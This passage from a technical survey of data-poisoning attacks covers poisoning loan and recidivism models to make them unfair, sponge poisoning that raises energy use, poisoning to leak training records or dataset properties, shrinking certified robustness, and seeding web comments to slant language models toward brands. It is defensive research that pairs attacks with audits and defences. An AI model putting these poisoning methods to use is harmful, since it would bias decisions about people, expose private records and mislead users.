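Here ℓ is the model's loss on one validation record, computed with the label shown regardless of the true label, and λ corrects for the groups' sizes. The first sum grows as the model refuses more of group B, and the second grows as it approves more of group A. The objective has no term for accuracy, but the model keeps some accuracy because refusal is correct for unqualified members of group B and approval is correct for qualified members of group A.

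To make each poison record, the attacker flips the label of a genuine record and then adjusts its features with the gradient method that Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines. The attacker flips the label first because a record that the model already classifies correctly has almost no gradient to follow. The adjusted features must stay within the range found in the training data.

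Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial datasets of 2,000 points and on COMPAS, which records whether 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, were rearrested within two years of release. Both a white-box attacker and a black-box attacker, who had only similar data and a stand-in model, widened the gaps between groups while affecting accuracy less. On COMPAS, wrong refusals rose in the disadvantaged group and wrong approvals in the advantaged group, as in the loan example. Once poison exceeded about 20%, the black-box attack became erratic and sometimes cut accuracy enough for an owner to notice easily.

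They also tested whether poison made against logistic regression worked on other kinds of model. It had a strong effect on support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but a weaker one on decision trees and random forests.

Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, adapted a method from Koh and colleagues for their influence attack. Its objective adds the model's ordinary loss to a measure of unfairness:

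$$\max_{P} \; L(V; \theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})\, d_{\theta}(x_i)$$

Here z is 1 for applicants in the advantaged group and 0 for the others, z̄ is the average of z, and d is an applicant's distance from the model's decision boundary, positive on the approved side. The sum is large when members of the advantaged group lie well inside the approved side and members of the other group lie well inside the refused side. The attacker also maximises the ordinary loss, and so is trying to make the model both inaccurate and unfair. A larger λ gives more weight to unfairness.

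Mehrabi and colleagues compared attacks on COMPAS, on a dataset of German credit records and on a dataset for predicting cocaine use, with groups defined by gender. Their influence attack raised unfairness the most. The original attack by Koh and colleagues, which targets only accuracy, greatly reduced accuracy but had little effect on fairness, and Solans and colleagues found the same for another accuracy attack. An attacker who wants an unfair model therefore needs an objective that takes group membership into account.

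### Attacks that copy records

Mehrabi and colleagues also describe an anchoring attack, which is faster because it needs no gradients. The attacker picks a member of group A who defaulted and adds copies of that record marked as repaid, then picks a member of group B who repaid and adds copies marked as defaulted. The copies, which keep the original person's group, shift the decision boundary past the chosen people and others like them, so the model approves more people in group A and refuses more in group B. The attacker can choose the two people at random or choose people with many similar neighbours. The anchoring attack usually harmed fairness more than Solans and colleagues' objective did, although Mehrabi and colleagues tested that objective with Koh and colleagues' method, not its original algorithm.

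Chan and Tong's attack also copies records, but chooses new ones as the model changes. The attacker works towards the worst case Chan and Tong consider, in which the model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, making both SPD and EOD equal to 1.

1. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. The attacker estimates which group's forged records would do more to widen the gap.
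3. The attacker finds members of that group whom the stand-in does not yet treat as intended, such as people in group B whom it approves.
4. The attacker copies some of those records, labels them all as repaid for group A or defaulted for group B, and adds them to the poison.
5. The attacker repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

Chan and Tong prove that unlimited poison of this kind forces a naive Bayes classifier into the worst case. Such a classifier multiplies the odds of repayment by one factor for each feature, as if the features were independent given the outcome. The factor for belonging to group A is P(A | repaid) / P(A | defaulted). Suppose each group has 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 repaid, so the factor starts at 1. The attacker adds k forged repayments in group A and k forged defaults in group B:

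$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{repaid})}{P(A \mid \text{defaulted})} = \frac{(500 + k)/(1000 + k)}{500/(1000 + k)} = 1 + \frac{k}{500}$$

With k = 1,000, there are as many forged records as genuine ones, and the factor is 3 for group A and 1/3 for group B. For the same prediction, a member of group B then needs odds from the other features nine times as high as a member of group A does. With k = 100, a poisoning ratio of 10%, the factors are only 1.2 and 1/1.2. The forged records also weaken the other features if those are unrelated to the false labels, and as more are added, the prediction eventually depends only on the group.

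The table shows changes in accuracy and EOD when the attacker added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones. For the anchoring columns, the attacker picked people at random, made 100 candidate sets of poisoned records and kept the set that raised unfairness most.

| Data and model | Accuracy, Chan and Tong | EOD, Chan and Tong | Accuracy, anchoring | EOD, anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
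| German credit, logistic regression | −0.235 | +0.828 | −0.065 | +0.370 |
| Drug use, logistic regression | −0.244 | +0.834 | −0.145 | +0.439 |
| Drug use, decision tree | −0.205 | +0.729 | −0.132 | +0.113 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −0.281 | +0.770 | −0.134 | +0.665 |
| COMPAS, decision tree | −0.306 | +0.775 | −0.017 | −0.036 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | −0.044 | +0.159 | −0.055 | +0.053 |

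Chan and Tong's attack works on decision trees, where anchoring often fails. At this budget, accuracy fell by more than 20 points in ten of the twelve combinations of data and model they tested, although they describe the attack as preserving overall performance. Much of that loss is unavoidable, because the group sizes and outcomes they report imply that a model that decided by gender alone would be right about 62% of the time on the German data, 59% on the drug data and 51% on COMPAS.

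The score used to pick the final set of poison also does little to protect accuracy. It adds up percentage changes, and unfairness usually starts low. A rise in unfairness from 0.2 to 1 counts as a gain of 400%, while a fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% counts as a loss of only 37.5%. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need to penalize lost accuracy more heavily or use less poison.

### Turning a fairness rule against accuracy

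Some developers train models under a fairness constraint, which allows at most a gap δ between the groups on the training data:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup P; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(\theta, D \cup P) \le \delta$$

Here Δ is a measure such as SPD or EOD. An attacker can also use the constraint to cause ordinary errors. In the loan example, the true-positive rate before the attack is 90% in both groups. Suppose an attacker adds 100 forged records of people in group B who supposedly repaid but look like typical defaulters. The model refuses all of them, so group B's true-positive rate in the training file drops to 450/600, or 75%. A bank that insists on equal rates can get them by refusing 75 more qualified people in group A, which lowers accuracy for that group from 90% to 82.5%. Among genuine applicants, the model is now unfair to group A, whose true-positive rate is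 15 points lower than group B's. Without the constraint, these forged records could have left the model unchanged.

Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked models trained in this way. The attacker maximises

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{accuracy loss}) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \gamma \cdot (\text{fairness gap})$$

where γ puts the two quantities on the same scale. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about errors, and with α = 0 only about unfairness. The attacker knows the model's structure and the constraint, and builds the poison one record at a time, each time adding the candidate that does the most damage to the current model. The poison can consist of genuine records, records with flipped labels or records with one altered feature.

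The table shows accuracy and EOD on COMPAS, with race as the group and a poisoning ratio of 10%.

| Poison | Accuracy, δ = 0.12 | EOD, δ = 0.12 | Accuracy, δ = 0.05 | EOD, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0.108 | 94.8% | 0.082 |
| Genuine records, α = 1 | 81.1% | 0.083 | 79.6% | 0.061 |
| Genuine records, α = 0 | 85.3% | 0.126 | 80.2% | 0.185 |
| Altered features, α = 0 | 90.8% | 0.195 | 89.7% | 0.207 |

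With α = 1, accuracy dropped by 14 points or more while the model became slightly fairer, so someone checking only fairness would find nothing wrong. When the attacker instead chose genuine records to harm fairness, the stricter fairness rule produced the less fair model. But when Van and colleagues constrained SPD instead of EOD, a stricter rule reduced the gap even under attack.

The accuracy losses probably overstate the danger. Van and colleagues trained a model on all the data, used only the 60% of records with the lowest loss for the clean training and test sets, and gave the harder records to the attacker. This explains why accuracy started at 95%, when other researchers get about 66% on COMPAS. It also means that restoring some of the difficult genuine cases counts as an attack. Van and colleagues also report no results for a model without a fairness constraint, so the experiment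 doesn't show how much of the damage the constraint caused.

### Biased updates in federated learning

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, use a fairness constraint in reverse. A dishonest participant trains on its own records but subtracts a measure of unfairness M from the loss:

$$\min_{w} \; l(w) - \lambda M(w)$$

The ordinary loss l(w) keeps the update useful for prediction, so it resembles an honest participant's update, while the second term widens the gap between the groups. Where M changes in jumps, the participant estimates M's slope by shifting the parameters slightly in both directions and comparing the results. The participant doesn't need to falsify any records or scale up its update.

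In the main experiment, ten participants trained a small network for 50 rounds on Adult, a set of census records for predicting who has a high income. The table gives accuracy and SPD. FairFed gives more weight to participants whose models improve fairness, and FairTrade has every participant train under a fairness constraint.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | One dishonest participant | Two dishonest participants |
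|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.8%, 0.371 | 72.4%, 0.443 | 71.3%, 0.498 |
| Krum | 67.0%, 0.267 | 72.6%, 0.383 | 71.7%, 0.389 |
| Median | 72.4%, 0.387 | 72.0%, 0.408 | 72.1%, 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.7%, 0.375 | 71.9%, 0.414 | 71.7%, 0.432 |
| FairFed | 70.8%, 0.368 | 72.3%, 0.442 | 71.4%, 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 70.8%, 0.020 | 70.0%, 0.049 | 69.7%, 0.084 |

Accuracy hardly fell. With plain averaging, one dishonest participant widened the gap by 7 points. The median and the trimmed mean reduced the effect but did not prevent it. FairFed did no better than averaging, because its weights are nearly equal when the participants have similar data. FairTrade's gap more than quadrupled with two attackers but was still far smaller than any other rule's gap without an attack.

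The accuracy figures are a weak test of stealth. Low incomes outnumber high ones by three to one in Adult, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 75% of the time, more often than any model in the table. (The figures may be averages over the two classes, in which case they are better than they look.) The paper's claim that the attack increases bias by "up to 90%" is also easy to misread. Kasyap and colleagues divide each rise by the value after the attack, and the 90% matches a case in which SPD went from 0.001 to 0.010, a tenfold increase but less than one percentage point.

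When Kasyap and colleagues divided the data among participants by a personal attribute instead of at random, the attack was no longer stealthy. With plain averaging and two dishonest participants, SPD reached 0.986, meaning the model decided almost entirely by group, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 50.3%.

### Attacking accuracy and fairness together

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, consider attacks on both fairness and accuracy by dishonest participants. To harm fairness, a participant swaps the groups in its own records, for instance by recording every woman as a man and vice versa, and trains on the result. To harm accuracy, it distorts its update using the method from *Fall of Empires*. Either every dishonest participant does both, or they split into two teams, one for each attack.

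Li and colleagues used the COMPAS and Adult datasets, with 20 participants in each round, a fifth of them dishonest. The table shows accuracy and the gap in true-positive rates on COMPAS when all participants have similar data. FairGuard is an earlier defence against swapped groups.

| Method | No attack | Swapped groups only | Both attacks, in two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.6%, 0.118 | 65.0%, 0.193 | 55.5%, 0.103 |
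| FairFed | 65.4%, 0.081 | 61.2%, 0.268 | 50.0%, 0.000 |
| FairGuard | 65.4%, 0.116 | 65.4%, 0.126 | 54.5%, 0.060 |
| Median | 65.8%, 0.127 | 65.7%, 0.165 | 65.7%, 0.211 |
| GuardFed | 65.9%, 0.044 | 65.4%, 0.004 | 65.8%, 0.048 |

Swapping the groups is among the clearest published examples of making a model unfair with almost no loss of accuracy. It worked even better when the participants' data differed widely. In that case, with plain averaging, the gap rose from 0.152 to 0.409 while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

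The combined attack reduced FairFed to guessing, and the gap between groups became exactly zero because the model was equally useless for all of them. Li and colleagues therefore accept a fairness score on COMPAS only if accuracy is above 60%.

Their defence, GuardFed, needs a small set of clean records on the server, equal to 1% of the original training data. The server generates four times as many artificial records that imitate these in how each feature varies and how the features go together. It then trains a reference model on this data and gives each record the weight

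$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \cdot P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group, label})}$$

Suppose a dataset contains two groups of 500 borrowers, and half of all borrowers repaid, but only 200 in group B did. Each of those 200 gets a weight of 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, and each of group B's 300 defaulters gets 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. Group B's repayers and defaulters then have a total weight of 250 each, so belonging to group B no longer predicts default.

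The server gives each participant a trust score:

$$\text{trust} = \max(0, \cos\varphi) \cdot e^{-\tau F}$$

φ is the angle between the participant's update and the reference model's update, and F is the gap in true-positive rates that the participant's model shows on the server's data. With τ = 10, two updates with a cosine of 0.8 score 0.49 if F is 0.05 but only 0.04 if F is 0.3. The server averages only the updates that score above a threshold.

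On both datasets, GuardFed kept accuracy steady and the gap below 0.1 even when half the participants were dishonest. However, a very high τ is risky, since at τ = 50 the model broke down under the combined attack on Adult.

The attackers in these experiments didn't try to get a high trust score. An attacker who knew the formula could keep F just low enough to pass, much as the participant in Kasyap and colleagues' work balances accuracy against unfairness. The server must also see every update, which secure aggregation prevents, and know which group each person in its clean records belongs to. Li and colleagues tested only tabular data and group attributes with two values.

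### Knowing or controlling the group

All these attackers use information about groups, but in different ways. Solans and colleagues' attacker needs to know which group people in a validation set belong to to calculate the objective. Kasyap and colleagues' participant needs to know the groups in its own records, but doesn't change them. When Van and colleagues' attacker adds only genuine records, it controls which records the developer receives, but not their groups or labels. A broker who decides which clients' applications reach the bank has that kind of control.

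The copying attacks, anchoring and Chan and Tong's, also require the attacker to attach false labels to people from a particular group, though the attacker can reuse real people's group membership. Only the attack in *GuardFed* depends on falsifying group membership.

A bank could leave the group out of the model's inputs. In the naive Bayes example, this would remove the factor that the attacker raised from 1 to 3. But the attacker could still forge records with features that are common in one group, such as certain postcodes or jobs, and the model could learn to penalise those. Leaving the group out also makes an audit harder unless the bank stores the group separately.

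### What an audit can find

A fairness audit counts each group's approvals and errors. In the loan example, it would find 90 wrong refusals in group B and 10 in group A, a difference that accuracy figures don't show. Approval rates are easy to monitor because they depend only on the model's decisions. True-positive rates are harder to monitor because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can measure these rates on past loans, but those went only to people whom an earlier model or loan officer approved.

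An audit also needs enough people in each group to detect a gap. If it covers 100 qualified applicants in each group, true-positive rates of 98% and 82% differ by about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With 20 in each group, the same rates differ by less than two standard errors, and the bank could dismiss the gap as noise. Small groups are therefore the hardest to audit, and they are also the easiest to harm without affecting total accuracy.

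Finding a gap does not prove that anyone attacked the model. On Adult, plain averaging produced an SPD of 0.371 with only honest participants, so the bank has to compare its model's SPD with that of an earlier model or one trained on records it trusts. Some attackers want the gap to be found. Mehrabi and colleagues mention one who makes a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency, which works only if somebody measures the gap.

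### What fair training can do

Training a model to be fair removes some unfairness whatever its cause, but it relies on data that the attacker may have changed. FairTrade kept the fairness gap small against Kasyap and colleagues' attack, probably because every honest participant was trying to reduce it. FairFed was less fair and less accurate than plain averaging when participants swapped the groups in their records. Chan and Tong did not test their attack on models trained for fairness.

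A bank can also correct a finished model, for example by approving more people in group B until the true-positive rates match, if the law allows it to use group membership this way. This works if the bank calculates the correction from records it has checked itself. When the correction relied on poisoned data in tests by Van and colleagues, a 10% poisoning ratio raised the corrected model's EOD from 0.095 to 0.190 and lowered its accuracy from 87.7% to 75.3%.

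## Which other properties of a model can poisoning change?

Poisoning can make a model use more computing resources, reveal more about its training data, or change its answers more easily in response to small alterations to the input. It can also make a language model generally favor one product over another. These attacks usually change accuracy little, though in some experiments it fell a good deal.

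### Running cost

Each unit in a neural network passes a number, its activation, to the next layer, which multiplies it by its own parameters. Many networks use units that pass on 0 whenever their result would be negative. Multiplying by 0 adds nothing to the answer, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications to save energy and time. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involve such zeros.

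Sponge poisoning trains a network to produce as few zeros as possible, so that the chip has little to skip. The attacker changes the training objective to

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; \theta) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in P} \sum_{j} \frac{\phi_j(x)^{2}}{\phi_j(x)^{2} + \sigma}$$

Here φⱼ(x) is the activation of unit j on input x, σ is a small constant, and P is the part of the genuine training data on which the attacker controls the update. The fraction is 0 for an activation of 0 and close to 1 for almost anything else. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 gives 0.99 and an activation of 10 gives almost exactly 1. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing by making activations large, and small ones need not change the predictions much. When Cinà and colleagues instead rewarded the overall size of the activations, energy use barely rose or fell, and one network's accuracy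 dropped from 77% to 19%.

The table shows results when the attacker altered 5% of the training updates. The energy figures are a chip's energy use when it skips zeros, as a share of its use without skipping.

| Data and network | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 70.8% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
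| Faces, ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 97.5% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 62.7% | 97.8% | 77.1% | 79.6% |

The energy share cannot exceed 100%, so the attack can at most cancel the saving from skipped zeros. For the network in the bottom row, cancelling the whole saving would multiply energy use by 1.6, and the attack came close to that. On a chip that carries out every multiplication, an attacker would gain nothing by removing zeros. The energy figures come from a simulated chip.

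The original attack requires influence over the training procedure. The examples in P are genuine and correctly labelled, so the harm comes from the extra term in the objective. An outside trainer or a participant in federated learning can add that term, but someone who only supplies data cannot. Cinà and colleagues leave an attack through data alone to future work. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, also describes sponge poisoning as a change to the objective for part of the data. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes the attacker as someone who controls a fraction of the training data, which makes the attack sound easier than it is. It also mentions SkipSponge, a later attack that edits a trained model's parameters without retraining.

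Researchers have since applied the same idea to smaller devices. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) uses the original training algorithm on models for devices such as phones. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) attacks models that process sensor data and proposes pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network, as a defence. An attacker who controls only data can still make training itself use more resources. The 2025 survey describes an attack that alters some examples to make useful features harder for the model to learn from them.

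An owner can detect sponge poisoning by measuring the energy used per prediction on the intended chip, or by counting the nonzero activations. It is hard to tell what level is normal, because the clean networks in these experiments used from 63% to 77% of the energy needed without skipping zeros. An attacker who knows the owner's limit can also lower λ to stay under it. The owner can try to repair the model by training it further with the sign of λ reversed. This reduced energy use from 98% to 56% in one face-recognition network, but only from 96% to 91% in a traffic-sign network, which also lost three points of accuracy. Cinà and colleagues found that a proper repair takes about as much computation as training a new model.

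### Revealing whose records were in the training data

Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Someone who knows that a person's record was used to train a medical model, for example, may be able to infer a diagnosis. The attacker usually checks how confident the model is about the record, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. For most examples the difference is tiny, but in *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) used poisoning to make it larger.

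Suppose a bank decides each application by a majority vote among the three most similar past loans, and an attacker wants to know whether the bank's file of past loans contains Anna's, which she repaid. The attacker adds two copies of her record to the file, one marked as repaid and one as defaulted, and a nearly identical record marked as defaulted. The attacker then submits an application with Anna's details. If her own record is in the file, the three closest matches are that record and the two copies, and the vote is two to one for approval. If her record isn't there, the nearly identical one takes its place and the vote is two to one for refusal.

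The attacker needs the model's decision about Anna to depend on whether her own record was in the file. Adding only correct copies would not have worked, because the model would then approve her either way.

Tramèr and colleagues attack neural networks by adding several copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and the correctly labelled original, if it is also in the training data, becomes an outlier that strongly influences the model's confidence. For one picture of a ship, without poisoning, confidence in the right label was 99.99 to 100% for networks trained on the picture and 99.98 to 100% for networks trained without it. With 16 mislabelled copies added, the range was 0.4 to 28.5% if the original was in the training data and 0 to 2.4% if it was not, so any confidence above 2.4% meant that the original had been included.

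On CIFAR-10, the attacker accepted a false alarm for one in 1,000 images outside the training data. At that rate, the attack recognised 7% of the training images without poison and 59% with eight mislabelled copies of each target. Recognition improved most for the images that had been hardest to recognise, from 0.1% to 43% with four copies, so even a person with an entirely ordinary record is not safe from this attack.

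When Tramèr and colleagues attacked 250 images at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies of them among 25,000 training images, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attacker with one target would add only a few copies, which should hardly affect accuracy.

The attacker must control examples and their labels, and know the target record or a very similar one. The attacker must also be able to query the finished model, because poisoning reveals nothing until the attacker submits the target and sees how confident the model is.

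The same method can reveal more than membership.

- On census records, an attacker who knew everything about a person except their gender recognised 30% of the women with 16 poisoned records per person, compared with 1% for an earlier attack without poison, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.
- A small language model had trained on text containing a secret six-digit number. The attacker chose the text before the number and added 64 passages in which zeros followed that text. The median number of guesses needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 to 230.
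- An attacker who supplied half of the training data, with every label set to the same class, could expose the other half more generally. To recognise half of the other party's images, the attack had to raise false alarms for only 3% of absent images, instead of 24%.

The last case could arise if two hospitals trained a model together using a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's records from the other. A dishonest hospital could follow the protocol exactly and still submit poisoned records.

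To measure this kind of leak, an owner can run a membership inference attack on the model and compare the model's confidence on training records with its confidence on similar records kept out of training. The owner has to look for individual records that stand out, because an average over all records may miss the problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, untargeted records leaked no more than before. Searching the data for identical records with conflicting labels would also find this poison, which Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to hide.

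Differentially private training protects against the attack even when the dataset is poisoned. Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler defense, capping the loss of each example. A moderate cap greatly weakened the attack on single images but left ordinary membership inference almost as effective as before. A stricter cap stopped ordinary membership inference as well, but lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%.

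### Revealing facts about the whole dataset

An attacker may want to learn about the dataset as a whole rather than any one person in it. If several companies pool their emails to train a spam filter, one of them might want to know what proportion of the others' emails are negative in tone, which could show that those companies are doing badly. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) describes a poisoning attack that reveals such proportions.

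Suppose two banks pool their records, and one wants to know whether 10% or 30% of the other's 900 borrowers had heavy debts. It expects that about a fifth of such borrowers repaid, and it adds 100 forged records of borrowers with heavy debts, all marked as repaid.

| Genuine borrowers with heavy debts | Of these, repaid | Repaid after poisoning | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (10%) | 18 | 118 of 190 (62%) | approve |
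| 270 (30%) | 54 | 154 of 370 (42%) | refuse |

Without the forged records, the model would refuse these applicants whichever proportion was right. The records make its decision depend on the proportion, so the attacker can learn which is right from a single test application. Here too, the attacker has to query the finished model, but needs to see only the decision, not the model's confidence.

Chase and colleagues prove that the attack works if the learning algorithm is accurate enough and there are enough uncertain cases whose outcome the poison can change. In their experiments, poison made up 9 to 10% of all training records, and the attacker guessed the right proportion more than 90% of the time. In one test, the attacker had to tell whether women made up 40% or 60% of the people in a set of census records. The attack also worked on a random yes-or-no feature that had nothing to do with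 the model's task. Too much poison made the attack less accurate because it drowned out the genuine data.

The attacker here chose between two proportions known in advance, had similar data, and trained hundreds of stand-in models to learn how to interpret the answers. *SNAP* (2022) reports a method that is 56.5 times faster and succeeds more than 90% of the time at low poisoning rates. The method can also estimate the exact proportion, or tell whether a property occurs anywhere in the data.

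Differential privacy gives no guarantee against these attacks, because it hides the effect of one record, not hundreds. The owner may notice that the model predicts the attacker's label too often, since all the poisoned records carry that label. In the experiments, the share of those predictions that were wrong rose slowly with the amount of poison. But these errors don't show which property the attacker was trying to learn about. To measure the leak directly, the owner would have to choose a property, train models on versions of the data in which it is more or less common, and check whether the models' answers differ.

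### Shrinking the certified range

A small change to an image, too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Randomised smoothing is a way to guarantee that changes below a certain size will not. The owner adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and uses the most common answer. If that answer has probability p_A, the runner-up has probability p_B and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than the certified radius r can alter the result:

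$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a vote of 99% to 1% gives a guaranteed radius of 0.58. A vote of 70% to 30% gives the same answer, but with a guaranteed radius of 0.13, less than a quarter as large.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, chose poison to reduce the average radius for one class. For example, a loan model might set its income threshold halfway between the average incomes of past defaulters and past repayers. In a toy file of six past loans, those averages are 20 and 50 thousand, so the threshold is 35. An attacker who lowers each defaulter's recorded income by 8 moves the threshold to 31. The model still classifies all six genuine borrowers correctly, but the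 defaulter on 30 is now only 1 away from approval instead of 5.

For neural networks, the attacker solves the usual two-level problem with the average certified radius as the outer objective. The inner problem is to train the model with one of three methods designed for robustness. The simplest trains on noisy images, MACER directly maximises the radius, and SmoothAdv trains on images altered to mislead the model. The attacker makes faint changes to training images of the chosen class without changing their labels.

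The table gives results for the attacked class, which was ships on CIFAR-10 and the digit 8 on MNIST. Misclassified images count as 0 in the average radius. The last column is the average radius divided by the accuracy, which gives the average for correctly classified images.

| Data and training method | Average radius | Accuracy in the class | Radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images, σ = 0.25 | 0.521 to 0.059 | 85.8% to 26.8% | 0.61 to 0.22 |
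| CIFAR-10, MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.593 to 0.379 | 83.8% to 72.4% | 0.71 to 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.504 to 0.271 | 78.8% to 55.8% | 0.64 to 0.49 |
| MNIST, noisy images, σ = 0.5 | 1.481 to 0.733 | 99.2% to 90.7% | 1.49 to 0.81 |
| MNIST, SmoothAdv, σ = 0.25 | 0.896 to 0.672 | 99.2% to 93.2% | 0.90 to 0.72 |

Part of the fall in the average radius comes from images that the model now gets wrong, so accuracy on the attacked class falls too. Overall accuracy may still look normal. If the other nine digits were unaffected, a loss of six points on the digit 8 would lower total accuracy by about 0.6 points. The loss on ships in the top row is too large to go unnoticed in total accuracy.

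The attacker has to design the poison specifically to change the radius. Poison designed to lower accuracy cut a normally trained network's accuracy on its target class in CIFAR-10 from 93% to almost zero, but a network trained on noisy images still reached 88%. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the victim will train, because poison made against one of the three training methods also worked against the other two.

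An attacker can shrink the radius by controlling only the features of some training examples, but benefits only if someone also alters the inputs the finished model receives. For images of ships, poisoning reduced the average change needed to fool the smoothed network in an actual attack from 1.75 to 0.13.

The model's owner would find the damage by computing the certified radius separately for each class on clean test images. The poisoned model's certificates are still valid, because the smaller range they give is correct. An owner who checks only accuracy, or relies on a radius measured before retraining, would miss the change.

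### Slanted recommendations in language models

Poisoning can teach a language model to favour a brand or a claim whenever the subject comes up, without a trigger. Such a bias is not always clearly distinct from a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that have no explicit trigger but affect inputs about a concept found in ordinary text. If that concept is cars, the result could be called either a backdoor or a bias about cars.

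*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* measures whether poisoning makes a model favour one of two rivals, using three pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The researchers wrote short questions and answers that favoured one rival in each pair for reasons such as safety or cost, and mixed them into the pretraining text. They then took new answers, swapped the two names, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%.

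| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | No poison | 0.001% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The slant was strong after pretraining but nearly disappeared after fine-tuning on clean data. The remaining two or three points may be partly chance, because there were only 20 test items for each pair of rivals. Poison without labels such as "Q" and "A" to mark it as a dialogue is harder to filter out, but at this model size it left no slant after fine-tuning. A product preference did outlast later training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which included larger models. Poison in the fine-tuning data can have a larger effect, as in Sun and colleagues' tests on creative writing, perhaps because less clean training follows it.

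An attacker could get slanted text into pretraining data by posting comments on other people's websites. One study found comments on 3.4% of the web pages it sampled. In simulations, 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters of an open training pipeline. Together, these figures imply that about 0.13% of all pages could carry a comment into the training data. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived this rewriting, but the gibberish used in some backdoor attacks did not.

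They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, a number taken from backdoor research. The slant experiment used much more poison. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% of the training text is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they tested. With one comment per page, the attacker would have to try about eight million pages, and the resulting slant would mostly disappear in fine-tuning.

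All of this evidence concerns training. Many assistants also search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. A slanted page could influence the answer that way without changing any parameters, which would be an attack on the model's input, not poisoning. The same comment could influence a model through both training and search. The scores above come from models that answered without retrieved text, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a slanted search result would sway an assistant.

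An owner can look for a slant by repeating the name-swapping test and comparing the score with that of a clean model of the same size. Clean models in the experiment scored between 51% and 57%, so a score slightly above 50% is not suspicious in itself. The test works only for names the owner thinks to check. Running it with web search off and then on would separate the two causes, since a slant that appears only with search on must come from the retrieved pages or from how the model uses them.

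## What must the attacker control for each goal?

An attacker can pursue nearly every goal either through training examples or through updates and code. The goals differ more in what else they require. For instance, a backdoor usually requires someone to put the trigger into the model's inputs, and leaking training records requires querying the finished model. The amount of data or number of participants needed for each goal is harder to compare, because published percentages measure different things and many experiments gave the attacker unusually easy conditions.

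### Requirements for each goal

The entries in the table have these meanings.

- Way in: the attacker needs at least one of the kinds of control with this entry.
- Needed: the published attacks fail without it.
- Helps: the attack can work without it, but is then weaker or takes more poison.
- Assumed: the main experiments gave the attacker this control, but the goal may not require it.

"Updates or code" includes the finished parameters and the order of the training data.

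| Goal | Training examples | Labels | Updates or code | Test inputs | Repeated access | Knowledge of the model | What reveals the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in general | way in | helps | way in | no | helps | helps | overall accuracy, compared with an earlier model |
| Training that never settles | way in | assumed | way in | no | helps | helps | training loss, compared with a clean run |
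| Failure on chosen inputs | way in | helps | way in | no, but must know them | helps | helps | errors on those inputs or that group |
| Hidden trigger | way in | helps | way in | needed, unless users supply the trigger | helps | helps | tests with the trigger, or a search for it |
| A chosen target model | way in | assumed | way in | no | helps | needed if the attacker only has data | the file's hash, or the length of updates |
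| Accurate but unfair | way in | helps | way in | no | assumed | helps | approval and error rates for each group |
| Higher running cost | untested | no | needed | no | assumed | assumed | energy per prediction |
| Leaked training records | needed | needed | untested | needed, as queries | no | helps | confidence on training records, compared with withheld ones |

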